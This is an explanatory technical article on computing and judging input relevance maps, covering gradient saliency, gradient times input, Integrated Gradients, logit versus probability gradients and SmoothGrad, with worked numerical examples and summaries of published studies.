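# Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Attention Rollout: computing and judging input relevance maps

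## What a relevance map is, and how attention works

A relevance map scores each part of a single input by how much it matters to a model's output. In a picture, the parts are pixels or small square patches, and people usually display the map as a heat map over the picture. In text, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers also call these maps "saliency maps" or "attribution maps". Three common ways to make one are gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Attention Rollout. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input value, and SmoothGrad averages such derivatives over noisy copies of the input. Attention Rollout works only on transformer networks and combines the weights they use to mix tokens.

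When a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", the relevance map for that label has one number per pixel. Large numbers on the dog's head suggest that the head determined the label. Large numbers on the grass suggest a shortcut, in which grass alone may raise the score for "dog" because dogs in the training photographs often stood on grass. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and expected the large numbers to fall on the object.

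In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in an unfinished sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer is singular because the subject is "key". But "cabinets" is plural and closer to the verb, so it can lead the model to the wrong answer. A relevance map over these five words should help a reader tell whether the model based its answer on "key".

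People want such maps because they can inspect a network's inputs and outputs but cannot easily follow the computation in between. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say users want to know which features mattered and by how much. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, are concerned with storm warnings and crop forecasts, and also point to the transparency duties that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems.

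### Class scores and gradients

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, then

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "car" into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so lowering the cat score from 2 to 0 raises the probability of "dog" to 0.94, although the dog score has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues faced this problem when they searched for an artificial image typical of a class, because the search could reach a high probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They therefore used the class score itself.

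The gradient of the class score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input value. A derivative of 0.3 for a pixel means that raising the pixel's value by 0.01, with everything else fixed, raises the score by about 0.003. This approximation holds close to the original input and may fail further away.

Backpropagation finds the derivative of the score with respect to every input value in one backward pass. Estimating the derivatives by nudging one value at a time would take a separate run of the network for each value, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Backpropagation starts at the score and works towards the input, multiplying the derivative so far by the derivative of each operation and adding the results where several paths meet. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but the weights stay fixed when computing a relevance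 map.

A toy network shows how the gradient is computed. Let $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, let $h = \max(0, z)$, and let the score be $S = 3h$. The function $\max(0, z)$ is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At $x = (1, 1)$, we have $z = 1$ and $S = 3$. Working backwards from $S$, the derivative is 3 with respect to $h$, stays 3 through the ReLU because $z$ is positive, and becomes 6 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. At $x = (1, 3)$, we have $z = -1$, so the ReLU's output and derivative are both zero. Both inputs therefore get a gradient of zero, even though a large enough increase in $x_1$ or decrease in $x_2$ would change the score.

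Simonyan and colleagues studied a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters at every position in an image and passes the results through ReLUs. Later layers respond to larger patterns, and the final layers turn those responses into one score per class.

### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in this paper), adds information about the token's position, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately.

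*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied almost the same design to images by cutting them into square patches and treating each patch as a token. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $HW/P^2$ tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Attention can connect opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

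Attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$ so that the numbers stay moderate, and applies softmax. The resulting weights $A_{ij}$ determine a weighted sum of the values:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

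If a token's query has scaled dot products of 2, 0 and 1 with the key vectors of "key", "to" and "cabinets", softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output is then 0.67 times the value vector of "key", plus 0.09 times that of "to", plus 0.24 times that of "cabinets".

The attention matrix contains all these weights. Row $i$ contains the weights used to update token $i$, and each column corresponds to a token that the update draws on. Softmax makes each row sum to one, but the columns need not, so a single token can have a large weight in every row. Models that generate text from left to right set the weights on later tokens to zero. In an encoder, the kind of transformer that Abnar and Zuidema trained, every token can draw on every other.

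Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and so its own attention matrix. The smallest of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' three models has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for one image. With 196 patches and one extra token, these matrices contain about 5.6 million attention weights in total. Making a single map of the image requires a rule for combining the matrices.

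A residual connection around each sublayer adds the sublayer's input to its output. Attention therefore adds to a token's earlier content without replacing it, so a token carries its own content forward even if its attention row gives it no weight. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then applies two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, a ReLU in the original design. It can change a token's vector a good deal, but it doesn't move information between tokens.

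The extra token in the count above is the CLS token, short for "classification". It corresponds to no word or patch, and many transformer classifiers compute their class scores from its final vector alone. In these models, information from the input must reach CLS through attention to affect the prediction. The CLS row of the last attention matrix shows how much weight CLS gives each position, but it isn't a reliable relevance map because, as Abnar and Zuidema point out, the tokens have mixed by then. The vector at the position of "key" already contains information from the other words, so a large weight on that position may not reflect a large contribution from the word itself.

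### Sensitivity, contribution and routing

The word "relevance" can mean three things. Sensitivity is how strongly the score responds to a small change in a feature. Contribution is how much of the score the feature accounts for. Routing is how attention carries information from the input tokens to the place where the model makes its prediction.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example to separate sensitivity from contribution. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, here called a bond and a share. Each dollar in the bond becomes 1.05 dollars and each dollar in the share becomes 10. The investor holds 100,000 dollars of the bond and 1,000 of the share, so the model predicts 115,000. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, which ranks the share far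 ahead, but the bond accounts for 105,000 dollars of the total and the share for only 10,000. Both rankings are correct. The derivatives are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but they are a poor guide to where the existing total comes from.

In a linear model, multiplying each derivative by its input gives that input's exact contribution. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe using the same multiplication to turn sensitivity into an estimate of importance in a language model, where it is no longer exact. One reason is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature grows and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the feature caused the entire rise. Gradients also don't add up to the score.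 *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) notes that the squared derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient, which has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for the class.

A feature's contribution is always measured relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the result. Sarpong and Commey show this with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives each feature half the credit, while $(1, 0)$ gives all of it to $x_2$, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

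Sensitivity and contribution can disagree even in a very accurate network. Higgs and colleagues compared them in a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three variables with known equations, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. The plain gradient was almost uncorrelated with the methods that weight the gradient by the input or closely resemble such a product, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When the comparison ignored signs, the correlation was at most 0.35. The team also used the equations to derive a separate reference answer for each family of methods, and each family matched its own reference. A system of three variables is much simpler than a photograph, but the result counts against treating the two kinds of map as rough versions of one true explanation.

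In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe an attention head as moving information between tokens, and show that which tokens it reads from is separable from what information it moves. The attention matrix records only which tokens the head reads from. Ferrando and colleagues note that it also omits the size of the vectors being weighted. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the result than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Class scores do not enter the attention matrix either.

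Gradient saliency measures sensitivity, and Attention Rollout estimates a version of routing, but readers of either map often want to know contribution. Even technical writing can confuse these measures with contribution. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as how much each input token contributed to a prediction, and lists attention rollout among the methods for it. Abnar and Zuidema, who proposed Attention Rollout, warned that it rests on many simplifying assumptions.

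### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. If the dog classifier relies on the grass, a map that outlines the dog is plausible but unfaithful, while a faithful map highlights the grass and looks wrong. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning.

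People cannot tell which maps are faithful just by looking at them. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the map. Ancona and colleagues add that people favour maps close to their own expectations over maps that may reflect the network better. A map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could spot errors from the odd-looking maps, even though all the scores would be meaningless.

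A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. One approach erases the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Researchers still disagree about how to turn this into a definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most authors define faithfulness only informally, and proposes two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs that those interventions create. The second condition matters because covering parts of a photograph with grey squares may change a classifier's output simply by making the photograph unlike anything in the training data. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank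 the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful. Because an explanation approximates the model, it loses information, and one can always find an input on which it fails.

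## Computing a gradient saliency map

A gradient saliency map takes one forward pass through the network, one backward pass and a few decisions about display. For a colour photograph, the usual procedure is:

1. Run the image through the network and choose the class to explain, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Use backpropagation to find the derivative of that class score with respect to every input value. Each pixel gets three derivatives, one for each colour channel.
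3. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
4. Keep the largest of each pixel's three absolute values as its saliency.
5. Find the 99th percentile of the saliencies and lower every larger value to it.
6. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and display them as brightness or colour.

Simonyan and colleagues set out the procedure up to the channel maximum. In symbols, the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

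$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|,$$

where $k$ runs over the red, green and blue channels. If a pixel's three derivatives are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, its saliency is 0.05. The map doesn't record that this number came from the green channel, or that more green would lower the score.

The choice of class matters because each class score has its own gradient. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a cat "dog" can make one map for "cat" and another for "dog" from the same photograph, which takes a second backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues made maps for the top-scoring class. For each photograph, they averaged ten maps made from cropped and mirrored versions, because their classifier averaged its predictions in the same way.

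Taking the absolute value removes the difference between pixels that would raise the score if brighter and pixels that would lower it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer maps for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They suggest that the sign in these images depends on context. For example, a ball gives negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign has a constant meaning, and a positive derivative is evidence for the class.

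A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and the cap keeps them from making the map too dark. Suppose nearly all the saliencies in an image are below 0.05 and one pixel has a saliency of 1. Without a cap, a pixel at 0.05 appears at 5% of full brightness, so the map looks almost black. Smilkov and colleagues found that a 99th-percentile cap is enough to prevent this, and it changes only about 500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

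Rescaling discards the overall size of the gradient. Two photographs whose gradients differ by a factor of 100 can produce equally bright maps, so a reader can compare pixels within a map but not between maps. The procedure has changed little since 2013. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 kinds of relevance map on eight image networks, most of them transformers. They computed each map for the predicted class, took absolute values and rescaled the map to between 0 and 1.

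### Pooling over patches and words

In a vision transformer, backpropagation continues through the patch vectors to the pixels, so the procedure gives a saliency for every pixel, as it does for a convolutional network. Averaging the saliencies of a patch's pixels (256 for a 16×16 patch) gives one number per patch.

The alternative is to stop the backward pass at the patch's vector and pool over its entries. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) did something similar in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients. They averaged over the vector entries at a late attention block and enlarged the resulting coarse grid to the image's size. This assumes that the vector at each position still represents the patch that started there, and they point out that a transformer doesn't guarantee it. Differentiating back to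 the pixels avoids the assumption.

Text always needs some pooling because a word is a discrete symbol, so the score has no derivative with respect to it. Backpropagation instead gives one derivative for each entry of the token's embedding, its initial vector. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to reduce these derivatives to one number: the L2 norm (the length of the gradient vector), the sum, and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. Other authors use the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or the mean, which ranks words the same way as the sum.

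These rules can give quite different scores. For a token with the gradient (0.3, −0.3, 0.1) and the embedding (2, 1, −1), the gradient's L1 norm is 0.7 and its L2 norm is 0.44, but its mean is only 0.03 because the first two derivatives cancel. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested the rules on models for which they knew the important words. They took three text-classification datasets and added examples in which invented tokens determined the label. The label depended on a single token in the simplest version and on a pair of tokens in the other two. Models trained on the mixed data reached almost 100% accuracy on new examples of the shortcut, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the first group must have relied on the invented tokens.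 They then measured precision, the share of the shortcut tokens that appeared at the top of the map's ranking.

| Pooling rule | Precision on BERT | Precision on LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

Each range covers nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. BERT is a transformer encoder, and an LSTM is an older network that reads text token by token. On BERT, the L2 norm reached at least 0.99 in seven of the nine cases, and the L1 norm did equally well. Averaging the same gradients gave poor maps, so cancellation can ruin a map that would otherwise work. On the LSTM, the dot product did better in most cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap on BERT is too wide to be due to chance. A paper that reports only "gradient saliency" for text omits how each token's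 gradient was turned into a score, which can determine whether the map works.

### The local linear approximation

Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by starting from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w \cdot I + b$, in which $I$ lists the image's values and $w$ has one weight for each. The size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network isn't linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function near the image $I_0$:

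$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w \cdot (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The gradient now takes the place of the weights. The authors also interpret a large derivative as a sign that a small change to that pixel would strongly affect the score. They note that Baehrens and colleagues (2010) had used a similar technique in Bayesian classification.

A network's gradient describes its behaviour only near the image where it was computed, unlike the weights of a linear model, which apply to every image. A ReLU network is exactly linear in some region around almost any input, but that region can be tiny. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient can change sharply between images that look identical to a person.

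To test whether the maps could locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which required entrants to name the object and draw a box around it. They treated pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours and pixels below the 30th as samples of the background. They then used a standard segmentation algorithm to separate object from background by colour, and drew the box around the largest connected object region. They repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

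Their top-5 error was 46.4%, meaning all five guesses were wrong for nearly half of the images. The winner, which trained on human-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before, which also trained on boxes but used methods that predate deep networks, had an error of 50.0%.

This was a notable result in 2013 for a network trained only on labels, and the gradient clearly carries some information about where objects are. However, the colour segmentation also contributed to the result. It was added because the map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. The result also doesn't show that the map is faithful, since a faithful map need not fall on the object.

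### Saturation

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate saturation with a network of two inputs:

$$S = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The score rises with $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $(0.3, 0.4)$ the score is 0.7 and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the value inside the ReLU is −1, so the score is 1 and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. The saliency map is therefore blank at $(1, 1)$, even though the score is at its maximum. The two inputs together account for the whole score, since setting both to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0.

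Something like this could happen in a dog classifier if either the head or the tail were enough to bring the score to its maximum. With both in view, small changes to either would not change the score. An input unrelated to the score would also get a gradient of zero, so a zero in the map can mean that a feature is irrelevant or that the image contains more than enough evidence of that kind.

Removing one feature at a time doesn't solve the problem. At $(1, 1)$, setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone to 0 leaves the score at 1. The effect appears only when both change together.

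*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats saturation as a violation of a basic requirement it calls sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The paper reports that in practice, violating sensitivity makes gradients concentrate on irrelevant features.

### Gradient times input

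The simplest modification multiplies each derivative by the input value, giving $x_i \, \partial S / \partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero, so it attempts to measure contribution relative to a baseline of zero. At $(0.3, 0.4)$ in the example above, the products are 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to the score of 0.7. At $(1, 1)$ both products are zero because both derivatives are, so the method doesn't solve the saturation problem. Shrikumar and colleagues still consider it often preferable to the gradient alone because it accounts for the sign and strength of the input.

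Multiplying the gradient by the input has drawbacks too. If the image format codes black as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, whatever its derivative. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where the map could never highlight the ball. They also warn that the product often looks sharper than the gradient because the photograph is sharp. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

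The gradient-times-input map also depends on the pixel coding. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two MNIST networks that give identical outputs, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other for the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. The second coding changes black pixels from 0 to −1 and white pixels from 1 to 0, so gradient times input is zero at every white pixel. The two networks therefore get different gradient-times-input maps, although their plain gradient maps are the same.

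Both methods can also give very different relevance values for nearly identical inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with output $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 9.99$, the derivative and its product with the input are both zero. At $x = 10.01$, the derivative is 1 and the product is 10.01, although the output has risen only to 0.01. The difference between the product and the output comes from the constant term, −10, which a relevance map doesn't show.

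### Integrated Gradients

One prediction doesn't determine a unique set of scores for thousands of inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, compare the task to solving for many unknowns with a single equation, and note that researchers narrow the choice by imposing axioms. Integrated Gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, came out of this approach. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, it adds up the gradient along the line between them:

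$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain. In the saturation example with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ during the first half of the path and $(0, 0)$ during the second half, so its average is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and each input gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between $F$ at the input and $F$ at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable network and for networks with ReLUs.

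The method takes more computation than the plain gradient because programs approximate the integral with a sum over many points, each of which needs its own gradient. The paper reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though its translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a way to check whether the sum uses enough points. In the example above, the total should be 1. With 20 evenly spaced points, each input gets 0.45, for a total of 0.90, and with 100 points the total is 0.98.

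The other drawback is that the map depends on the choice of baseline. Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel that equals the baseline scores zero, so a black baseline gives the black ball a score of zero, just as gradient times input does. With a white baseline, the ball could get a nonzero score, but the white background would score zero. The paper recommends a baseline that has a near-zero output and represents a complete absence of signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet these criteria but can produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask authors to report the baseline and the path along with the map.

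Integrated Gradients solves the saturation problem in principle, but evidence is mixed on whether it gives better maps in practice. In the shortcut experiment by Bastings and colleagues, Integrated Gradients on BERT with an all-zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input. Using the model's "mask" token as the baseline raised the precision range to 0.47–0.99, still below that of the plain gradient's L2 norm. On the LSTM, however, Integrated Gradients usually found more of the shortcut tokens than the plain gradient did.

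Two tests by Nishankar and colleagues compared these methods on images, though neither measures faithfulness. The first checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the rate was 0.82 with the plain gradient, 0.86 with gradient times input and 0.92 with Integrated Gradients. For a standard vision transformer, all three had rates of 0.64 or 0.65, barely above the 0.61 of a random pixel. The second test measured how much the maps changed under small perturbations of the image. Integrated Gradients made the transformer's maps more stable, with an average change of 1.11 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 2.69 for the plain gradient.

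### Logit or probability

All of these methods require a choice of output to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues argued for the logit when generating artificial images, because a search could otherwise raise the class probability by lowering the scores of other classes. They added that optimising the probability gave visually poor results. They also used the logit for their saliency maps.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue against using logit gradients. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies each exponential by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $g$.

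With two classes and two inputs, $x$ and $y$, one classifier could have the logits $(2x,\ 0)$ and another $(5y,\ 5y - 2x)$. The first logit exceeds the second by $2x$ in both classifiers, so the classifiers give identical probabilities for all $x$ and $y$. The gradient of the first class's logit is $(2, 0)$ in one classifier and $(0, 5)$ in the other. The first saliency map therefore attributes the prediction entirely to $x$ and the second entirely to $y$, although $y$ has no effect on any probability.

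The gradient of the log-probability doesn't have this problem. It equals

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j = \sum_j P_j \left( \nabla S_c - \nabla S_j \right),$$

and anything common to all the logits drops out of the differences. In the example it is $(2P_2,\ 0)$ for both classifiers, where $P_2$ is the probability of the second class.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine $g$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) concludes that two training runs could in principle produce equivalent classifiers with very different logit maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect with a deliberate change to a real image network, which badly distorts the network's logit heat maps but leaves its probability heat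 maps unchanged.

In ordinary networks, though, logit gradients are usually far from arbitrary, and Srinivas and Fleuret tried to find out why. They treated the logits as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and proposed that the gradients are informative when this model fits the real data. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with extra loss terms that improved or worsened the fit. They then replaced the pixels ranked lowest in each map and measured the remaining accuracy. The maps were more informative in networks with a better fit and least informative in the network with a worse fit. On this account, a logit map describes what the network has learned about how a class looks, which may differ from what it uses to tell the classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients.

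The two positions partly answer different questions. Suppose that fur raises the scores for "dog" and "wolf" equally, and that no other class is in contention. The logit map for "dog" highlights the fur, but the probability map leaves it out because it doesn't help to separate the two classes. Simonyan's worry is about the reverse case, where a pixel scores highly in the probability map for "dog" only because it lowers the score for "wolf". That pixel is relevant to why the network chose "dog" over "wolf", but not to what raises the score for "dog".

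Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the difference in a replication of work by Wang and Wang (2022). They made small changes to the input images of nine networks. Changes along the logit's gradient raised the logit. To raise the probability and the accuracy, they used a gradient that points in the same direction as the probability's gradient. It subtracts the gradients of the competing classes' logits, each weighted by its class's softmax share among the competitors. They also compared Grad-CAM maps and two related kinds for images in which two classes were both likely. The maps for the two classes looked much alike when computed from the logits and were almost complementary when computed from the probabilities.

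The common objection to using probabilities is that their gradients approach zero when the network is confident. In the two-class example, the first class has a probability of 0.88 at $x = 1$, and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $x$ is 0.24. At $x = 3$, the probability is 0.998 and the derivative is 0.005. The first classifier's logit has a derivative of 2 at both points. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, uses the logit for this reason.

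The objection matters little for a plain saliency map of a single image. The gradient of the probability is $P_c$ times the gradient of the log-probability, so every pixel changes by the same positive factor, which rescaling removes. The vanishing factor, $1 - P_c$, is also the same for every pixel. Dividing the gradient of the log-probability by it gives the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit and need not vanish as confidence grows. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) considers the log-odds for this purpose in a related problem, tracing a language model's predictions to its training data. The probability, log-probability and log-odds therefore give the same map of one image after rescaling, unless the gradients become so small that numerical noise obscures them.

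The factor does matter when a method adds up gradients from several inputs, as Integrated Gradients does, because it gives some inputs more weight than others. Bastings and colleagues found that switching between logits and probabilities made a clear difference only for Integrated Gradients. Their models turned a single score into a probability, which multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number, so the plain gradient's ranking could hardly have changed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that using the logit in a variant of Integrated Gradients lowered its score on a faithfulness test in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that the logit is still the more common choice for plain gradients in explanation research, though the paper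 itself uses the negative log-probability.

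## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input with SmoothGrad

Gradient saliency maps of photographs usually look speckled. Many of the bright pixels fall on the object, but others are scattered over the background in no recognisable pattern. To look for the cause, Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives of a single pixel while slightly changing a photograph. They drew Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and added it to the image in increasing proportion. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image correctly. Yet the pixel's red, green and blue derivatives fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

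Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the speckle comes from essentially meaningless local variation in the derivatives. Ordinary training does not make derivatives vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump whenever a unit switches on or off. In the toy network $S = 3\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$, for example, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 6 as $2x_1 - x_2$ passes zero, and a real network has many such units. If the conjecture is right, the average gradient over nearby images should be more meaningful than the gradient at one point.

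They left open a rival explanation, that the map is accurate and the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. The experiment can't rule this out. It follows only one pixel of one image in one direction, and the score can change even when the label doesn't. A derivative that changes quickly is still correct at the point where it was computed. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) smooth their own maps but still call it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

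### The procedure

Nobody can average the gradient over every image near a photograph, so SmoothGrad takes a random sample of them:

1. Choose the class to explain, a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to every input value of each.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen class score for each copy. The class stays the same even if the noise changes the network's prediction.
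4. Average the $n$ gradients for each input value, keeping their signs.
5. Display the result like a plain gradient map.

As a formula,

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose a pixel on the object has derivatives of 4, 1, 3, −1 and 3 in five noisy copies, while a background pixel has 3, −4, 2, −2 and 1. The averages are 2 and 0, so the object pixel stands out. In a map made from the second copy alone, the background pixel would have four times the saliency of the object pixel.

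Smilkov and colleagues also applied this averaging to two other gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and found that it made both kinds of map more coherent. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass.

### Noise level, number of copies and cost

Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as a share of the range between the image's lowest and highest values. On ImageNet photographs, 10% to 20% gave the best balance between a sharp map and one that kept the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied from image to image. For pixels coded from 0 to 255, a level of 15% is a standard deviation of 38 brightness steps, which is clearly visible. The experiment that motivated the method used far less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is 1% of the range if pixels are coded from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad therefore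 averages over a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which the gradient's sharp swings appeared.

They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies because each additional copy reduces the random error by less. If a pixel's derivative has a standard deviation of $s$ across noisy copies, the random error of its average over $n$ copies is about $s/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.45$s$ with 5 copies, 0.20$s$ with 25, 0.14$s$ with 50 and 0.10$s$ with 100, so going from 50 to 100 doubles the computation but reduces the error by only about 0.04$s$. Because some error remains, two runs on the same image give slightly different maps. Nishankar and colleagues fix the random seed so that others can reproduce theirs.

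Every copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so a map from 50 copies takes about 50 times the computation of a plain gradient map. If the base method already uses many gradients per map, that number is multiplied by the number of copies. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) averages Integrated Gradients maps over noisy inputs. With 20 copies and 50 points on each path, such a map would take 1,000 gradients.

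Recent work mostly uses settings close to the original ones. Bacha and George used 10% noise and 50 copies for a convolutional network, and 20 copies with $\sigma = 0.1$ when they compared architectures. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used 20 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$.

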